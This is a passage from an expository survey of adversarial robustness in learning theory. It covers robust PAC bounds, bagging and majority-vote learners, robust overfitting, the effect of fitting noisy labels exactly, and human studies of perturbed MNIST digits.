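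Gourdeau and colleagues show that Find-S is a robust learner against an adversary who can flip on the order of log n bits. Their proof treats short and long ground truths separately. Find-S exactly recovers a ground truth with k variables, with probability 1 − δ, from about 2^(k+1) ln(n/δ) examples. For 100-bit strings and δ = 0.01, that is about 4,700 examples when k = 8, but 19 million when k = 20.

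If the ground truth is long, Find-S does not have to recover it. A random string sets about half of the ground truth's variables to zero, which is too many for the adversary to change. The Find-S hypothesis contains all of those variables, so it and the ground truth are both negative on every string the adversary can produce. The same proof works for any distribution in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. The thesis extends the result to decision lists, sequences of if-then rules that each test at most a fixed number of bits.

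### Asking for labels

A learner that can choose a string and ask for its correct label avoids much of this difficulty. In the dictator example, one membership query on a string that starts with 10 identifies the ground truth. For a monotone conjunction on n bits, n queries are enough. Each query asks for the label of the all-ones string with one bit set to 0. If the label is negative, that bit's variable belongs to the ground truth. Once the learner knows c everywhere, it can output a hypothesis with zero error-region risk at every budget.

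Queries help much less if the learner can ask only about strings near its training examples. Under the uniform distribution, the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions still grows exponentially with the adversary's budget, probably because almost all strings near the training examples are also negative when the conjunction is long.

The thesis therefore considers a stronger kind of query. The learner submits a hypothesis and asks whether it agrees with c everywhere within a distance λ of a training example. If it does not, the learner receives a counterexample. When λ is smaller than the adversary's budget, distribution-free learning remains impossible for many classes. The thesis gives algorithms that succeed when λ equals the budget. Such a query demands a lot of a human annotator, who would have to check the hypothesis on every string within the adversary's reach.

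### Fitting every perturbation

The remaining results concern corrupted-instance risk, which needs only the original labels. A hypothesis robustly fits a training example (x, y) if it gives the label y to x and to every allowed perturbation of x. Robust empirical risk minimisation chooses the hypothesis in the class that robustly fits the most training examples. In practice, developers approximate this with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attack a network and train it on the perturbed inputs.

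In a robustly realizable problem, the robust minimiser fits every training example robustly. In ordinary learning, fitting enough random examples guarantees a low risk if the class has finite VC dimension. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that fitting the examples robustly does not guarantee a low robust risk, even for a class of VC dimension one.

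The construction uses 300 points far enough apart that the balls around them do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these points, the class contains one hypothesis, which is positive everywhere except at a single spot in the ball around each chosen point. That spot is never the chosen point itself, and no two hypotheses share a spot.

This class cannot shatter two instances. Shattering them would require one hypothesis that is negative on both and another that is negative only on the first, but no two hypotheses in the class are negative on the same instance. The VC dimension is therefore at most one.

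Let D be uniform over 200 of the 300 points, with every label positive. The hypothesis whose spots all lie near the other 100 points has zero corrupted-instance risk, so the problem is robustly realizable. Every hypothesis in the class has zero ordinary risk, because each one labels all 300 points positive.

After 100 examples, the learner has seen at most 100 of the 200 points that D can produce. A proper learner must output a hypothesis with 100 spots, and its best choice is one whose spots all lie near unseen points. But D can produce at least half of all unseen points. If the 200 points are chosen at random, on average at least 50 of them have a spot nearby, so the expected corrupted-instance risk is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for all sample sizes into a single class of VC dimension one that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples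 it gets.

An improper learner can solve the 300-point problem easily. At most one hypothesis is negative at any spot, so the majority vote of any three different hypotheses is positive everywhere and has zero corrupted-instance risk.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for every set of allowed perturbations. Their algorithm used boosting, which trains hypotheses one after another and concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. However, their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension d, and they left open whether it could be improved.

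### Bagging robust hypotheses

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the exponential dependence to a linear one. The algorithm is a form of bagging:

1. Pick a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, and take the first t of the m training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, with replacement.
3. Run the robust minimiser on this draw.
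4. Repeat the first three steps many times and output the majority vote of the resulting hypotheses.

In a robustly realizable problem, the vote's corrupted-instance risk is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof begins with a fixed rule that replaces each instance x with one allowed perturbation φ(x). Classifying φ(x) correctly is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d, and any hypothesis that fits the training examples robustly also fits them after this replacement. The overlap bound for majority-of-three therefore applies. If p(x) is the probability that a hypothesis trained on a random sample misclassifies φ(x), the average of p(x)² is at most a constant times d/m.

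Montasser then chooses the rule that moves each x to the perturbation on which a hypothesis is most likely to be wrong. The average of p(x)² is still small, so for most instances only a minority of the hypotheses are wrong even on the worst perturbation, and the vote is correct.

The argument fails for a single hypothesis because the adversary can choose the perturbation after seeing that hypothesis, whereas φ must not depend on the training set. In the 300-point class, every hypothesis misclassifies an input near each of a third of the points, but all the other hypotheses classify that input correctly.

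If every instance has at most k allowed perturbations, one run of the robust minimiser is enough, but the known bound on the number of examples contains an extra factor of about log k. For 100-bit strings with up to ten bits flipped, the natural logarithm of k is about 31. Bagging removes the log k factor from the bound.

### How many hypotheses must vote

Montasser's vote uses on the order of d* + ln(1/δ) hypotheses, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every possible pattern of predictions occurs on some instance. For linear classifiers, d* is about the same as the VC dimension d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

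In ordinary learning, a vote among three hypotheses is enough to be optimal. Montasser proves that robust learning can require many more hypotheses if the learner can access the class only through the robust minimiser. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that calls the minimiser fewer than d* times can fail. On some robustly realizable problem, its corrupted-instance risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples it has. For d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls to rule out this failure.

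The proof puts the robust hypothesis in a class so large that the minimiser is unlikely to return it. For almost every new instance, there are then two points to which each returned hypothesis gives the same label, although a robust classifier must label one positive and the other negative. The learner cannot determine which point is positive, so it is wrong about half the time. More examples do not help because the new instance usually comes from a part of the input space that the training set does not cover.

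### The leave-one-out proof

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) independently proves the same bound for robustly realizable problems. Its method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs the robust minimiser on those it keeps. The final classifier is the majority vote of the classifiers trained this way on all 2^m subsets of the training set.

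Take m examples that some hypothesis in the class fits robustly. For each example, train the vote on the other m − 1 and check whether any allowed perturbation of the omitted example fools the vote. Let q be the number of examples for which one does. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d, however large m is. For each of these q examples, fix one such perturbation and call it the example's witness.

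1. If the vote fails on example i, at least half of the subsets that omit i give a hypothesis that is wrong on i's witness. Half of all subsets omit i, so at least a quarter of all subsets give such a hypothesis. Averaged over all subsets, a hypothesis is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the witnesses.
2. At least one subset in 16 must give a hypothesis that is wrong on q/5 or more of the witnesses. Otherwise, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5), which equals q/4.
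3. For each hypothesis, list the witnesses it gets wrong. Because the class has VC dimension d, there are at most (eq/d)^d different lists when q is greater than d. Some list of at least q/5 witnesses must therefore come from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
4. This step uses robust fitting. If a subset contains example i, its hypothesis is correct on every allowed perturbation of i, including the witness. Every subset that gives the list in step 3 must therefore omit all the examples whose witnesses are on it. There are at least q/5 of these, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit them all.
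5. Comparing the two fractions gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows faster, and the inequality is false once q reaches 60d. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

Step 4 needs more than ordinary consistency, because a hypothesis that labels the kept examples correctly could still be wrong on their witnesses. Subsets containing those examples could then also give the list.

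The count gives a bound on risk if we draw m + 1 random examples and hold out one at random. The vote trained on the other m fails on the held-out example with probability at most 60d/(m + 1), so its expected corrupted-instance risk has the same bound. With d = 20, this bound reaches 5 per cent at about 24,000 examples. To get a bound that holds with high probability, the learner trains a separate vote on the first t examples for each t from about m/4 to m − 1, then takes a majority vote among them.

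Running the minimiser on all 2^m subsets is infeasible for any real training set. A random sample of subsets gives the same guarantee up to constants. The number of runs per vote grows with d* and only logarithmically with m. The runs do not depend on one another, so they can happen in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting in the 2019 algorithm.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover problems that are not robustly realizable, where the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class. This takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, compared with (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case. Both figures match those for ordinary learning up to constants. No learner can do better in general, because robust learning with a perturbation budget of zero is the same as ordinary learning. Montasser's bound for the non-realizable case has extra logarithmic factors.

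### Why the dictators are not a counterexample

A dictator's output changes whenever an adversary flips the bit it copies, so every dictator has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, even when it is the ground truth. The dictator problem is therefore not robustly realizable, and the bounds for realizable problems do not apply to it. The bound for non-realizable problems does, but it guarantees only a risk close to that of the best dictator. Since that risk is 1, every hypothesis meets the guarantee.

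The running example shows the difference in standards more clearly. With a budget of one flip, the four-variable h has the lowest corrupted-instance risk of any monotone conjunction, half that of the ground truth. With enough data, robust empirical risk minimisation over monotone conjunctions will therefore almost certainly choose h over the ground truth. That is the correct choice for minimising corrupted-instance risk, even though h misclassifies three strings and the ground truth misclassifies none.

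The conflict disappears if the ground truth belongs to the class and no allowed perturbation changes the true label. The problem is then robustly realizable and the two risks are equal, so the 2026 bounds also limit the error-region risk. In each pair of functions used in the impossibility proof, the two functions agree on z but differ one flip away, so at least one of them changes its label within one flip of z. The assumption about perturbations rules that function out as the ground truth. Without this assumption, a learner with low error-region risk has to find where the true label changes in regions where it has no examples.

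### When accuracy is cheap and robustness is not

The 2026 theorems give guarantees for the worst distribution. For a particular distribution, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple Gaussian model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018).

In this model, each instance has n features. Positive instances are centred on a vector θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1, and negative instances are centred on −θ. Each feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of order n^(1/4), so the label is hard to predict from a single feature.

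One training example is nevertheless enough, with high probability, to achieve an ordinary error rate of at most 1 per cent. The learner multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier sums over all n features.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to ε can keep the noise from cancelling by choosing the direction of each change according to the sign of that feature's weight. The absolute values of the weights add up to order n^(5/4), so the adversary can shift the classifier's score by order εn^(5/4). The useful part of the score is of order n, so changes of order n^(−1/4) per feature are enough to reverse most predictions.

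Averaging over more examples makes the weights less noisy. Schmidt and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, ε²√n examples are enough for a robust error rate of 1 per cent if ε is at most 1/4 and not too close to zero. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least about ε²√n/log n examples. With fewer, the expected robust error is close to 1/2, which a classifier can achieve by always giving the same label. For the lower bound, they show that an adversary can shift both classes so that the two look the same given only what can be learned about θ from the training set. The shift depends on the training set but not on the classifier, so one perturbation per class works against every algorithm.

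This is consistent with the 2026 theorems. Linear classifiers on n features have a VC dimension of about n, so the worst-case number of examples grows in proportion to n for both ordinary and robust learning. The Gaussian model is much easier, taking one example for accuracy and on the order of √n for robustness. The adversary therefore removes some of the advantage of an easy distribution, but √n is still well below n.

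Robust learning may need no extra examples on a similar-looking distribution. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, and one example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images networks needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which has colour images.

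Some of the extra examples do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split corrupted-instance risk into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part corresponds to prediction-change risk, so estimating it requires no labels. With enough unlabelled data, robust learning in the Gaussian model needs almost as few labelled examples as ordinary learning. A training method based on this idea improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

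### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often fit their training images robustly but do much worse on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified every training image correctly even under attack. Its accuracy on test images was 87 per cent without an attack but only 47 per cent with one.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training makes this worse. They use the term robust overfitting for what happens after a certain point in training, when the robust training loss keeps falling but the error on attacked test images rises. The table gives this test error, in per cent, at its lowest point during training and at the end.

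| Images | Budget per pixel | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Stopping early was the best remedy Rice and colleagues found. With it, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported error of 43.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 had looked like a substantial improvement. Larger networks still overfitted, and neither standard regularisation nor ordinary data augmentation did better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled data sometimes did, though the results fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. The lowest errors in the table are slightly too low because the stopping point was chosen using the test images, but this can hardly explain the eight-point gap on CIFAR-10.

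The 2026 theorems allow for robust overfitting because they concern votes, whereas adversarial training normally produces a single network. In the 300-point class, a single robustly fitted hypothesis can have a high corrupted-instance risk even when a vote has none. It is unclear whether this explains robust overfitting in neural networks. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learners fail for any neural network class of practical interest. Schmidt and colleagues suggest instead that datasets such as CIFAR-10 may be too small. The theorems cannot settle the question because their bounds, like the ordinary VC bound, are uninformative for large networks.

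Robust fitting is not always harmful. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many large networks have near-zero training error under attack and also do well on attacked new data. The result requires good-quality data, well-separated classes and a suitably limited perturbation budget. The proof constructs these networks mathematically, so it does not show that adversarial training would find one.

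Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote of adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would reduce robust overfitting. The theory gives some reason to try it, but adversarial training is already much slower than ordinary training, and each network would learn from only about half the images.

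## What happens when wrong training labels are fitted exactly

A hypothesis that fits a wrong training label misclassifies that instance. If 5 per cent of 1,000 training labels are wrong, a hypothesis that fits all 1,000 misclassifies 50 training points. The effect on the risk depends on how far the errors spread around these points and can be negligible. Adversarial risk can still be large, because an adversary only has to move an instance to one of the 50 points.

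### Benign overfitting

A hypothesis overfits when it fits both the pattern behind its training labels and the noise in them. The overfitting is benign if the hypothesis's risk is still close to the lowest possible.

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each instance the label of the closest training instance. It fits every training label, but its overfitting is not benign. Under random classification noise at rate η, the closest label is wrong with probability η, so with plenty of data the risk settles near η. The disagreement rate settles near 2η(1 − η), which agrees with the limit that Belkin, Hsu and Mitra give for this rule in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018). A majority vote among k neighbours is much more robust to such noise, as *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) proves, but it no longer fits every training label.

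Belkin and colleagues proved that a weighted vote can do both:

1. Find the k training instances nearest to x.
2. Give each one a weight that grows without limit as x approaches it, such as t^(−a), where t is its distance from x divided by the distance to the next neighbour after the k.
3. Average the k labels with these weights and predict "positive" if the average is above 1/2.

At a training instance the weight is infinite, so the rule returns the recorded label. A short distance away, the other neighbours outweigh a single wrong label. The proof assumes that D is uniform over a well-behaved region of d-dimensional space, that the probability of a positive label changes smoothly, and that a is below d/2. Under these assumptions, the disagreement rate approaches the Bayes error if k grows at a suitable rate with the sample size.

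Linear classifiers overfit benignly for a different reason. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) considers the maximum-margin classifier, whose flat boundary stays as far as possible from the training points. When the training examples are nearly at right angles to each other, the classifier's weights are the sum of the true signal and a combination of the examples' noise. In high dimensions, the noise in one example is nearly at right angles to every new instance, so it can make the classifier fit that example's flipped label with little effect on its predictions for new instances. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) extended such results to many more distributions, with and without wrong labels. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025)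 covers boundaries that need not pass through the origin, and finds that the conditions this adds are strictest when labels are noisy.

### Five flipped labels on an interval

Let D be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the ground truth be negative everywhere. The training set has 100 instances, at 0.005, 0.015, and so on up to 0.995. Five of them, at 0.105, 0.305, 0.505, 0.705 and 0.905, are wrongly labeled positive.

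The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on an interval of length 0.01 around each flipped point. A pointwise memoriser, which is positive only at the five flipped points, also fits every label. A majority vote of the three nearest neighbours is negative everywhere, so its training error is 5 per cent. The table gives the adversarial risk of each classifier. Each risk is the same under the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions because the true label never changes.

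| Budget, r | Nearest neighbour | Pointwise memoriser | Vote of three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0 |

The concentration argument does not apply to the memoriser because its risk is zero. An adversary with a budget of 0.05 can still cause it to make errors on half of all instances.

More training data makes the memoriser more vulnerable. If m training instances fall at random and each label flips with probability η, an instance away from the ends of the interval is vulnerable with probability 1 − (1 − 2rη)^m. For r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this probability is 39 per cent with 100 training instances and 99.3 per cent with 1,000.

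Belkin and colleagues proved a general version for classifiers that fit every label and whose risk tends to the lowest possible. If labels can be wrong anywhere in the instance space, then for any distance, a large enough sample will probably leave every instance within that distance of a misclassified one, even though the probability of the misclassified set tends to zero. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares this to raisin bread, where the raisins are small misclassified regions around each wrongly labelled training point. Random perturbations usually miss these regions, but a targeted search finds them easily.

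### How many examples guarantee vulnerability

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, put numbers on the sample size. Their theorem assumes random classification noise at rate η and N balls of radius r/2 that meet three conditions:

- Together, the balls have probability at least p.
- Each ball has probability at least q/N.
- The true label is constant within each ball.

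If m ≥ (N/(ηq)) ln(N/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m recorded labels has a corrupted-instance risk of at least p at budget r.

In the proof, a random example lands in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least ηq/N. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most e^(−ηqm/N), which is at most δ/N. Summing this bound over the N balls shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a wrongly labelled example. Every instance in a ball is then within r of an example that the classifier labels wrongly.

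In the interval example with η = 0.05, using 20 pieces of length 0.05 gives p = q = 1. For δ = 0.01, about 3,040 random examples guarantee that a budget of 0.05 makes every instance vulnerable. Halving the noise rate doubles the number of examples needed. Halving the budget slightly more than doubles that number on a line, but in three dimensions it also requires about eight times as many balls.

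Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, doubted that real datasets contain suitable balls, each with only one class. Their theorem allows any distribution. Choose a closed and bounded region with probability P, and let N be its covering number, the fewest balls of radius r/2 that cover it. If

m ≥ (8N/(Pη)) ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the recorded labels has a corrupted-instance risk of at least P/4. The proof finds balls that hold a fair amount of probability from a single class and together cover much of the region. With enough data, each of them contains a wrongly labelled example from that class.

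This bound is more general but weaker. For the interval, it needs about 26,500 examples to guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 25 per cent. A well-chosen region can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For example, if one ball covers a cluster containing 20 per cent of the data, then N = 1, and about 4,240 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5 per cent, regardless of the number of dimensions.

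Both theorems assume that label errors are random, but an adversary who chooses where to put wrong labels gains little. Paleka and Sanyal show that random noise causes at least half the adversarial risk of the worst such poisoning, provided that the random case has twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor.

### Experiments with random and human errors

Sanyal and colleagues built a toy problem from one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They attacked it with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not fit the flipped labels, and its test error and adversarial error both stayed low. When the pixel noise was strong, the network fitted every label, and for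 a range of label-flipping rates its test error stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply.

The adversarial examples clustered around wrongly labelled training points in the network's internal representation, as the theory predicts. The network had far fewer adversarial examples after 20 training iterations, when it had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error rose much faster with label noise than ordinary test error did.

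Paleka and Sanyal compared random label errors with human ones. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the networks fitted every label. They used three sets of labels: the originals, the majority choice of three human annotators, and labels with random errors at the same rate as the human ones, about 9 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 40 per cent for CIFAR-100. Random errors led to higher adversarial risk than human errors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the originals.

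Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which few other images resemble. Suppose half of all instances are spread over 10 common types and half over 100,000 rare ones, with the types far apart. A training set of 2,000 examples with random errors at a rate of 5 per cent has about five wrong labels in each common type. If the budget is nearly large enough to turn any instance of a type into any other instance of the same type, almost half of all instances become vulnerable. If the errors instead fall only on the rare types, at a rate of 10 per cent, there are still about 100 wrong labels, but they affect at most about 100 rare types, which together hold 0.05 per cent of the probability. A classifier can then fit every label and remain robust almost everywhere.

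In support of this, Paleka and Sanyal found that the images people mislabelled had higher memorisation scores. This score measures how much a model's performance on an example improves when that example is included in training. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) suggests that human errors might also do less harm because they depend on features of the image, so a network may learn them as a pattern without memorising individual examples. Both explanations could be true, since some errors may follow a pattern while others fall on unusual images.

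### High dimensions and the choice of hypothesis

The theorems do not explain these image experiments, because the covering numbers are far too large. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.2 per pixel, covering every possible image takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that 10^784 examples are needed. Yet the effect appears with MNIST's ordinary training set of tens of thousands of images.

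The gap seems to remain even though real images fill only a small part of this space. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the CIFAR-10 data would need to have fewer than two dimensions for the covering number to explain the results. They based this on the perturbation budgets needed to reach an adversarial error of 80 per cent, which were 0.001 with 70 per cent label noise and 0.004 with 10 per cent.

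Even a better proof cannot remove the problem without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider points spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the true label depends on whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold. They prove that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels and still have an adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows. The points are so far apart that very few instances lie near a wrongly labelled one. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

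That classifier is wrong only very close to the flipped points, but the errors of trained networks may not be so confined. Paleka and Sanyal compare two hypothesis classes on data from a line segment in a plane. The first can fit a wrong label by changing its prediction on a tiny piece of the line. To fit each wrong label, the second needs a T-shaped region that meets the line at a point but spreads out above it. An adversary can push many correctly classified instances up into the bar of the T, so a few wrong labels are enough to cause a large adversarial risk. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer become vulnerable in a similar way with only polynomially many examples.

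A hypothesis class can also protect against wrong labels by being unable to fit them. Sanyal and colleagues describe instances on a line, clustered around whole numbers. Each instance's true label is the parity of certain bits of the nearest whole number. A learner restricted to parities cannot fit the wrong labels, but with enough data it has zero risk and zero adversarial risk for budgets below 1/4. A learner that can use any union of intervals can fit all the labels and still have zero risk, but every union that fits them has an adversarial risk of at least 10 per cent.

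The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concludes that adversarial vulnerability comes from non-robust features, not from memorisation. These features help to predict the label, but small changes can disrupt them. The survey presents this as an inference, in the absence of relevant studies, and it is hard to reconcile with the toy MNIST results. The survey is right, though, that fitted label noise cannot be the only cause, and Sanyal and colleagues agree. They reduced adversarial error on CIFAR-100, without changing any wrong labels, by training a network on the 100 detailed classes and then merging its outputs into broader ones.

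### Does adversarial training leave wrong labels unfitted?

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 per cent of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomised labels. If the experiment used all 60,000 MNIST training images, 9,000 labels were randomised and roughly 8,100 of them would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

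Stronger adversarial training leaves more of the training set unfitted, including unusual images with correct labels. In one comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on the training set and 95.25 per cent on the test set. With adversarial training at a Euclidean budget of 1, these fell to 86.03 and 81.62 per cent. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the loss in test accuracy to rare kinds of image that the network no longer memorises.

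The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarial training makes networks more resistant to label noise. It describes a method that uses the number of attack steps to select training examples whose labels are probably correct.

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can also fit noisy data and still have near-optimal ordinary and adversarial risk if the perturbations are moderate. This does not contradict the vulnerability theorems, which apply only when wrongly labelled examples lie within the perturbation radius of many instances.

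### Predicting numbers

The sharpest recent results concern regression, where the output is a number and the risk is the average squared error against the true function. Noise then shifts every training value a little, instead of flipping a few labels. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear regression with more weights than examples. If w is the vector of learned weights and R the ordinary risk, the adversarial risk lies between

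r²‖w‖² + R and 2(r²‖w‖² + R),

with ‖w‖² averaged over the training data. Fitting noise makes the weights large. In the benign regime, as the sample grows, R tends to zero while the adversarial risk of the smallest-norm exact fit tends to infinity, even though the true function is robust. Without noise, the learned weights are a projection of the true ones and cannot be larger, so the adversarial risk does not blow up.

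Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove limits on the robustness of every method that fits noisy values exactly, including neural networks of any design. They assume a smooth true function, Gaussian noise and inputs spread throughout a d-dimensional cube. The limits depend on m·r^d, roughly the number of training points within the adversary's reach, where m is the sample size and r is the adversary's budget. Once m·r^d is of order 1, the worst-case adversarial risk no longer tends to zero as the sample grows. When m·r^d exceeds a multiple of log m, the risk grows like log(m·r^d), and always predicting zero would eventually do better. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". In higher dimensions the adversary needs a larger budget to do this damage, as in classification. With 50,000 examples, the critical budget m^(−1/d)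 is 0.00002 for d = 1 but 0.34 for d = 10, leaving constants aside.

They also ran simulations with 80 training points on a line. The table shows the median squared error for one of the three true functions they tried.

| Method | Fits exactly | No attack | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Weighted average with infinite weight at training points | yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
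| Nearest neighbour | yes | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-norm neural network | yes | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The weighted average, which is related to Belkin and colleagues' rule, is almost as accurate as the local polynomial without an attack, but its error is five times as large under attack.

For very wide neural networks, stopping training early avoids the damage. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves, for an idealised model of such networks, that stopping at the right time gives the best possible rate of adversarial risk. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the adversarial risk grows like log(m·r^d). In an experiment with ten training points and a network 100,000 units wide, the early-stopped function was smooth, while the final one had sharp spikes at the noisy points.

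### Exact fitting when every label is correct

Exact fitting can reduce robustness even without noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study linear regression in which the adversary may only make changes that leave the true value unchanged. They split the error in the learned weights into a part along the true direction and a part perpendicular to it. Both parts have equal weight in ordinary risk, but the perpendicular part has extra weight in adversarial risk.

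A penalty on large weights stops the model from fitting the data exactly. It shrinks the error at right angles to the true direction faster than it increases the error along that direction, so it lowers the adversarial risk even when it doesn't lower the ordinary risk. Donhauser and colleagues prove a similar result for adversarially trained linear classifiers. They also found that early stopping made small networks more robust on MNIST images of 1s and 3s with doubtful examples removed. These findings are compatible with Hao and Zhang's noiseless result, since an adversarial risk can stay bounded and still be higher than necessary.

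Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of the transformer networks used for images in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. In each input, one patch carries the class signal and the rest are random noise. If the signal is strong enough and the attack budget is moderate compared with the signal's length, adversarial training on correct labels brings the training loss under attack close to zero, and the error on new attacked inputs is also very small. Their bound on that error rises as the budget approaches the length of the signal.

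## When the correct label of a perturbed input is unclear

Most of the attacked-image experiments described so far compared the classifier's answer with the original image's label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the usual test on CIFAR-10. The adversary may change each pixel by up to 8/255, and robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the original label under every such change. Comparing with the original label is correct if no allowed change alters what the image shows. Researchers usually assume this, because checking it requires people to label the perturbed images.

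### Small changes that turn one digit into another

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a small change could turn one MNIST digit into another. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test image to look more like it. One version could change each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another could change pixels by any amount but altered only a few, about 26 of the 784 on average when it succeeded. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limits.

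Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The few-pixel changes succeeded on 55 of 100 images. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the program succeeded on 21 per cent of images and the researcher on 26 per cent. With a budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 per cent and the researcher on 88 per cent. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness doesn't explain these results. A budget of 0.4 is therefore too large for the original label to be reliable, and even 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, is too large for at least a fifth of the images.

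Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the images whose label had changed. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new label people had given. ABS and Binary-ABS are models designed to be robust.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | 0.3 per pixel | 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
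| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

Every robust classifier did worse than the ordinary network. The percentages come from small sets of images. The ordinary network also missed two thirds of the changes at 0.3, so robust training worsened an existing weakness. In a further experiment with training budgets from 0 to 0.4, networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often.

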